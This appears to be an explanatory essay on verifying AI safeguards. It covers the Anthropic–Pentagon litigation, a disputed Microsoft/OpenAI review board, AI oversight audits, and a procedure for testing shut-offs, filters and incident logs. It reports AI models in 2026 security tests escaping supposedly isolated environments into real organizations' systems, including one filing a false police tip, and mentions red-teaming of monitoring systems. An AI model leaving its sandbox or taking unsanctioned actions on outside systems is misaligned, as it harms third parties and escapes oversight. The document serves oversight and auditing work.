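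The courts differed on why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, citing Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and the memo's references to the press. The D.C. majority found that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Part of this difference may come from the scope of the two cases, because Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Both courts were inferring a motive, which access logs can't establish.

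Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. case, read the 2018 law more narrowly. She argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage" and so refers to subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, it doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, takes the opposite position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, though both positions are compatible with the same technical facts. The institute says that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage.

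On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point elsewhere. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would mostly concern law and procedure, so it could change the result without changing what anyone knows about Anthropic's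 access.

#### How the Department assessed the risk

The Department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing. He explained that a reorganization had moved AI risk assessments to his office. He may have known more about the technology, but he was no more independent than the auditors in Gujarat whom the polluting plants chose and paid. An assessor with no part in the negotiations would have had less reason to treat a hard bargaining position as a threat.

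The memo is also weaker evidence because Michael finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Earlier, the Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Officials made those records before the dispute and for other purposes, so they weren't written to help either side. The records can't show that Anthropic remained trustworthy after relations broke down, but they make a long-standing technical weakness less likely.

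Nobody showed Anthropic the memo before Hegseth acted on it. Lin concluded that the claim about live access rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which the company could easily have cleared up. The D.C. majority considered the lack of advance notice harmless in the case before it, because the Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth still refused to reconsider in June. By then he had committed himself in public. An overseer who sends a technical accusation to the other party before acting on it loses little time and may discover that the two sides are describing different models.

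#### Sworn statements, private emails and a leaked memo

Michael's sworn evidence changed within a week. On March 17 he declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. His March 24 declaration discussed only the risk from model updates. Lin saw this as a shifting justification and a sign that the stated reasons were not the real ones. Another possibility is that Michael had read Anthropic's evidence and corrected himself.

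An oath gives more protection against false statements of present fact than against wrong predictions. "We have no access to the installed model" is a statement of present fact, and one log entry could prove it false. "They would probably shut it off" is a prediction about other people's behaviour, which Michael could make sincerely and never face proof that he was wrong. An overseer should give sworn statements of present fact considerable weight if an opponent has had the chance to check them, and treat sworn predictions as opinion.

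Private messages can reveal what a party believed when it wasn't addressing a judge. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which had called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) describes the emails between the two men as a fight over guardrails, not access. The emails are good evidence of what the negotiators cared about, but they can't show what Anthropic was technically able to do, because neither man was examining the system itself.

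Government lawyers also cited an article in support of the designation. In it, the news site The Information published a leaked document that it said was a memo from Amodei to his staff, in which he criticized the Department and described the safety arrangements in OpenAI's military contract as "safety theater". The lawyers' own index dates the article March 4, so it can't have influenced Hegseth's March 3 decision. If the memo is genuine, it shows how Amodei described the dispute to his employees. It is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, because he runs a competitor and gives no sign of having tested them.

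Even a neutral summary of a court record needs checking. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page in a database of court cases, states that Henderson dissented because Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not", and anyone relying on it alone would get the dissent backwards. The page also gives two different volume numbers for the published opinion. Its editors had nothing to gain from either error.

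### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI never had to defend their accounts of their joint review board, the Deployment Safety Board, in court. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the board reviewed new models before release. The journalist Keach Hagey describes a less orderly process in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She reports that in late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three features of GPT-4, the company's next model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that OpenAI's directors heard about it from an employee.

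While reporting *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* asked Microsoft about the Indian tests, and a spokesman said that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. The spokesman may simply have asked the wrong team, but either way, a large company's confident denial was unreliable when nobody had yet searched the records.

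The acknowledgement is the strongest evidence in this episode, because Microsoft had no reason to invent a fact that embarrassed it. Toner's account of the three features is less certain. She later voted to remove Altman, so she is not a neutral witness, and the joint board could have approved the other two features without recording it. But her account is based on documents as well as memory, and an overseer cannot check an approval that nobody wrote down.

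Microsoft's 2023 description could still be accurate, because it covers how the safeguard was designed, while the Indian tests concern whether it worked in practice. To check whether it worked, an overseer could list every time people outside the two companies used a new model, and look for an earlier approval of the same version. The list should include small trials, because a company may not think of a trial as a release.

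### Tests that reached real systems

In several security tests in 2026, AI models reached real organizations' systems from environments that were meant to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

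A developer who says the test environment is isolated may be repeating in good faith what they heard from whoever set up the network. Network records of outgoing connections can confirm the claim, but the model's instructions can't, because they come from people who hold the same belief.

Anthropic reported four incidents, and British government testers reported a separate case that is not among them. An overseer comparing the two accounts might suspect that Anthropic had left one out, but its report covered only a defined set of cases.

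Labs and the organizations affected can also agree about what happened but disagree about how serious it was. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies, and called the impact minimal. In one case a Claude model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip ended up marked as spam, which supports Anthropic's view of the harm, but the police objected to how long it took for anyone to tell them where the tip came from. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

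Disclosures like these are fairly credible evidence that the admitted events happened, since a company gains little by inventing a break-in. They are much weaker evidence that the list is complete or that the harm was small, because the company chose which logs to search and how to describe the results. The affected organizations could help check both, but the Philadelphia police had no way to tell that an AI model had written the tip. Such organizations need the lab to give them the dates, the network addresses and the text its model sent before they can search their own records.

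## Testing the disputed safeguard, and a procedure for overseers

Sorting statements by version and date resolves many conflicts, but two companies may still contradict each other about whether a safeguard works. More letters are unlikely to settle the disagreement, so the overseer can read the safeguard's settings, compare both companies' logs, use the safeguard on the live system, or plant harmless incidents and count how many each company reports.

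| Test | What it can show | What it can miss | Access the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | Whether the safeguard is on, and since when | Whether it works | A read-only view of the live account and its change history |
| Compare logs | Whether both companies recorded the same commands and events | Events that neither system logs | Time-stamped copies from both, with a shared identifier |
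| Use the safeguard live | Whether it works that day | Failures under other conditions | Help from whoever operates it, and permission to interrupt the service |
| Plant incidents | What share of known events each company reports | Kinds of event the overseer didn't plant | Test accounts, and one trusted contact at each company |

### Reading settings and comparing logs

Reading a setting takes minutes, so it should usually come first. The overseer needs to see the account that serves real customers, because a practice copy may have different settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "configuration drift", in which the auditor examines one set-up and the company runs another. A system can become riskier without changes to the model itself if someone adds a tool, loosens a filter or sends some users to a different model at certain times of day. The change history is as important as the current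 setting, because a filter that is on during the overseer's visit may have been off for months beforehand.

Companies may object that their settings are trade secrets. To find out whether a filter was on, an overseer can ask for just that setting and its history, without reading the system prompt. If the overseer needs more, its staff can work on a monitored computer at the company's office. Software can also let an assessor test a model while both sides keep their material private. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, PySyft, but as of January 2026 only on small systems outside normal service.

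Logs show what happened when someone used the safeguard. A stop request should appear in both companies' logs, and the agent's activity should end soon afterwards. If only C's log has the request, the request may not have reached B, B's log may be incomplete, or someone at C may have added the entry later. The overseer should copy both logs at the same time and only then choose which hours to examine. Otherwise, a company could alter the entries for those hours beforehand or pick hours that leave out its failures.

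Company lawyers may worry that the logs will expose customers' data or end up as evidence in a lawsuit. The overseer can first ask for only times, conversation numbers and actions, and then ask for the text of a conversation only when the two logs differ on it.

### Using the safeguard on the live system

To test a shut-off, the overseer should measure the time from the stop request to the agent's last action in any system, including those of other companies. After a model stops answering, a payment system can still carry out instructions the model sent a minute earlier.

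A few successful tests are weak evidence that a shut-off is reliable. If C's shut-off failed at random 60 percent of the time, it would still pass three monthly tests in a row about 6 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the shut-off works at least nine times in ten, the regulator would need 29 successes in a row (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05), which would mean 29 interruptions for the retailer. But shut-offs seldom fail at random. They are more likely to fail because something has changed, such as a password or a model version, so a single live test after each major change is probably more useful than a long series on an unchanged system.

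The interruptions also cost money, and C may ask to schedule them, which would let it rehearse. As a compromise, C could list the hours when an interruption would cost too much, such as a sale weekend, and the regulator could choose from the rest without saying which. Whoever is on duty then has to run the test. But the regulator won't learn how the shut-off performs during a sale, which may be when C most needs it.

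### Planting harmless incidents

Comparing logs can't show how many events both companies missed, but the regulator can measure this by creating events itself. It opens customer accounts under invented names, buys goods with its own money, and sends messages that the filter should block. With help from a contact at C, it can also make the agent refuse a few valid refunds for the regulator's purchases. It keeps a sealed list of these events and later checks which appear in each company's incident report.

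The contacts at B and C have to know about the plan so that staff don't alert real customers or call the police, but the people who compile the incident reports must not know. Because security tests in 2026 reached real companies' systems, the regulator should also make sure that nothing it plants can spread beyond B and C.

Suppose the regulator plants 50 events that both companies are able to see, with this result:

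| | C reported it | C did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| B reported it | 24 | 10 |
| B did not report it | 6 | 10 |

B's completeness is 34 out of 50, or 68 percent, and C's is 60 percent. With 50 events, C's true figure could plausibly lie between about 46 and 72 percent.

The ten events that neither company reported are just as useful. Capture-recapture estimates the number of such events from the overlap between two logs. If the regulator had assumed that B and C report independently, this method would have given an estimate of only two or three. The true number is four times as high, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 4. The regulator can now use that ratio when it estimates real incidents, instead of guessing how strongly the two companies' reports depend on each other. With so few events, however, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 14.

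This works only if planted events are about as easy to notice as real ones. The regulator should vary how serious they are, because a company that hides serious incidents might report every trivial one. If B and C know that planted events exist but not which ones, both will probably report more carefully. That is good for safety, but the measured completeness will then overstate how complete their reports were in earlier months.

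A company might also fear that a planted data leak would count against it legally. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, meaning legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. More simply, a regulator can state in writing that planted events won't count in C's incident total or lead to a penalty.

### What each pattern of answers suggests

The overseer rarely has time to run every test on every safeguard. The pattern of answers can show where to start.

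| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next check | What the result means for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies claim it | It is running; each relies on the other; both repeat the same document | Read the setting on the live account, then use the safeguard once | If it is off, it existed only on paper. If it works, it works now, and only logs can cover earlier months |
| Neither claims it | Nobody runs it; a third company does; they know it by another name | Describe the event it should stop and ask each company what would happen | If nothing would stop the event, the safeguard is missing. If something would, find out who operates it |
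| One affirms it and the other denies it | Different versions, accounts or definitions; one can't see it; one is mistaken or lying | Ask each for the log of its last use, then test it live | A success shows that it exists, though the denial may still have been honest. After a failure, nobody should rely on it |
| Incident counts differ | Different definitions or views of the system; missing reports | Match the lists by conversation, then plant incidents | If completeness is low, a low count is no evidence that the safeguard works. If it is high, definitions probably explain the gap |
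| The accounts match word for word | A shared template; one company wrote both; an agreed story | Ask who wrote each account and from which records, then ask about details | If separate logs support both, they count as two pieces of evidence. Otherwise they count as one |
| One company doesn't answer | Wrong contact; no records; legal worries; concealment | Write to a named engineer, and get bills or the other company's logs | Silence alone leaves the safeguard unproven. The other records may show whether it ran |

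An overseer could easily miss a safeguard that neither company claims, because the two reports agree. To find it, the overseer has to start from a list of harmful events rather than from the companies' answers.

Matching wording in two accounts is more suspicious than matching facts. Two accurate logs should show the same stop time, but two engineers are unlikely to describe the stop in the same sentence. The regulator can ask each engineer separately about details a prepared statement would leave out, such as who was on duty, what they tried first and which screen they had open. People who took part will remember some of these details differently, so small differences are reassuring.

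Auditing has two rules that help when a company doesn't answer. The PCAOB counts a reply that someone is unable or unwilling to respond as no response, so the auditor still has to look for other evidence after a polite refusal. It also notes that an auditor who suspects fraud can address the request to a particular person at the organization. At B, that should be an engineer who runs the platform rather than the manager who handles C's account.

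*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, saying that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This is sensible if the inference stays narrow. Until C shows that the shut-off works, the regulator can decide what the agent may do as if there were no shut-off, though the refusal doesn't prove that the shut-off is broken.

### The procedure, applied to A, B and C

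The order of the steps matters because a regulator that tests too early may test the wrong version, and sharing its findings too early gives the companies time to agree on a story. In the invented case, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Fix the system version and the period. The regulator limits its questions to C's live refund agent, the account it runs in, and the months from April to June. C mentions that it moved to a newer model on 14 May, so the regulator treats the weeks before and after that date as two systems.

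2. List who runs each safeguard. From the contracts and B's platform manual, the regulator writes down who supplies each safeguard, who turns it on and who would notice if it failed. For the shut-off, C asks for a suspension and B carries it out. For the filter, B is the supplier, but the regulator can't find anyone whose job was to turn it on.

3. Question the parties separately. B and C receive blank requests on the same morning. B finds three requests to suspend an account, all for C's practice account, which it had left out of its first search. C confirms that it ran its monthly tests there. The regulator also asks A where its two incidents came from, and A says that B told it about both.

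4. Match the answers. A's two incidents are among B's nine, so they add no independent evidence. Five of B's nine are customers swearing at the agent, which the regulator doesn't count as incidents. C's list contains only one of the other four. It also contains three wrong refunds that B had no way to recognize, which makes seven incidents in total.

5. Test the disputed items. An engineer at B opens the settings of C's live account while the regulator watches. The filter has been off since C opened the account, and the regulator has C turn it on that afternoon instead of waiting for a final report. The live shut-off test follows on a Tuesday evening that C didn't know about in advance. B suspends the account within a minute and the model stops, but C's payment system issues six more refunds over the next 11 minutes because the agent had already queued them. The suspension also takes down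 C's product search, which runs in the same account. Staff might therefore hesitate to use the shut-off in an emergency. Over the next two weeks the regulator plants ten messages for the filter to block and ten wrongly refused refunds. B reports all ten blocked messages. C reports eight of the refusals but only two of the blocked messages, because it compiles its incident list from customer complaints, and people who try to trick an agent don't complain when they fail.

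6. Require correction. C has to make queued refunds stop with the agent, move the agent to its own account, and compile its incident list from logs. A has to correct its statement that C can stop the agent "at any time". Each correction has a deadline and a description of the evidence that will close it. USDA OIG did much the same with its four recommendations on the department's AI, which have completion dates between June and December 2026. Most of the evidence it asked for, however, consists of written policies, templates and processes, which can show that a process exists but not that anyone follows it. The regulator therefore also asks C for test results.

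7. Recheck. In October, again without notice, the regulator repeats the live test. The agent and the refund queue both stop within a minute and the product search stays up. The regulator plants ten more messages for the filter to block, and C reports nine of them.

The regulator can now say that the filter was off from April to June, that nobody had tested the shut-off on the live agent, and that the shut-off would have let queued refunds through there. It has found seven incidents, whereas the companies reported two, nine and four. It has found no lies in their reports. B searched too few accounts, C described tests on a practice copy as if they covered the live agent, and A assumed the platform could do something it couldn't.

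These findings will expire as the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each certification state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and become invalid when they change. If C adopts another new model in November, the regulator should repeat at least the live test. Applying the whole procedure to every safeguard would be a heavy burden for a small retailer. Restricting the live tests to disputed or high-risk items reduces that burden.

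### What outside assessors can examine at AI companies

The regulator in this example can order companies to open their accounts. Outside assessors of the large AI developers depend mostly on what each developer agrees to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance and gives very rough costs:

| Level | Duration | What assessors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
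|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of logs, past incidents, records of decisions, staff in several teams | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Every model and internal process, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
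| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, only the first level of audit was achievable. The second needed further work on protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods. The third looked very difficult, and the fourth looked infeasible. Even a third-level audit might miss collusion among several parties, which is a particular concern when the companies running a system are business partners.

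*Frontier AI Auditing* applies these levels only to developers, not to companies that merely deploy or integrate other companies' models. It says that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. Auditing only the developer would also be insufficient, because even the best possible audit of A would not reveal that C's filter was off.

A compliance review checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, count 12 companies with such a framework by May 2025, two of which, Anthropic and G42, had committed to outside reviews. A reviewer could use organization charts, internal reports, staff interviews, or the code and monitoring systems. In Homewood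 and colleagues' "minimalist" version, the reviewer sees only the charts and similar documents, and the company discloses only that a review took place, so an overseer would learn almost nothing from it.

Homewood and colleagues take the danger of leaks seriously, citing a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They propose logging every file a reviewer opens, dividing sensitive material among reviewers, and vetting reviewers the way companies vet new employees. Some of the cost is the same regardless of the review's size, so smaller developers may not be able to afford it.

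#### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. That month, the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such evaluations be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organizations that would work inside the company.

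The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, and selected internal evaluations. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

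Other terms protect Transluce's independence. It takes no payment from OpenAI, it will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the limits of its work in a four-month project by a team of six, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These disclosures are valuable because they let readers tell whether evaluators looked and found nothing or were unable to look.

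Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge, which seems right given Transluce's own description.

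OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could exploit. But the published report should then state both what the assessors first found and what OpenAI changed, or readers may think a recently repaired safeguard had worked all along.

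Assessors with inside access can find real weaknesses. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report finding gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week exercise in July and August. METR published their findings in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An interview is useful only if the employee feels free to answer. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

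The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

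The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To find out whether that happened here, a reviewer would need to read the policy and the messages, and learn how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule. METR should have its own copies of whatever Korbak sent it, so the reviewer wouldn't have to rely on OpenAI's records or Korbak's memory.

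Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, other employees may have concluded that talking to an evaluator can get them fired. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship among the obstacles to compliance reviews, although they also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. An assessor who hears no complaints in the months after a disputed dismissal should therefore treat that silence as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

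Before the interviews begin, the company and the assessor should agree in writing on what staff may say and show. Employees also need a way to reach the assessor without their managers knowing, which a list of approved contacts makes difficult. To protect people who come forward, the assessor can also interview a random group of staff. If 20 people from B's platform team each spend half an hour with the regulator, B can't easily tell which of them mentioned the filter.
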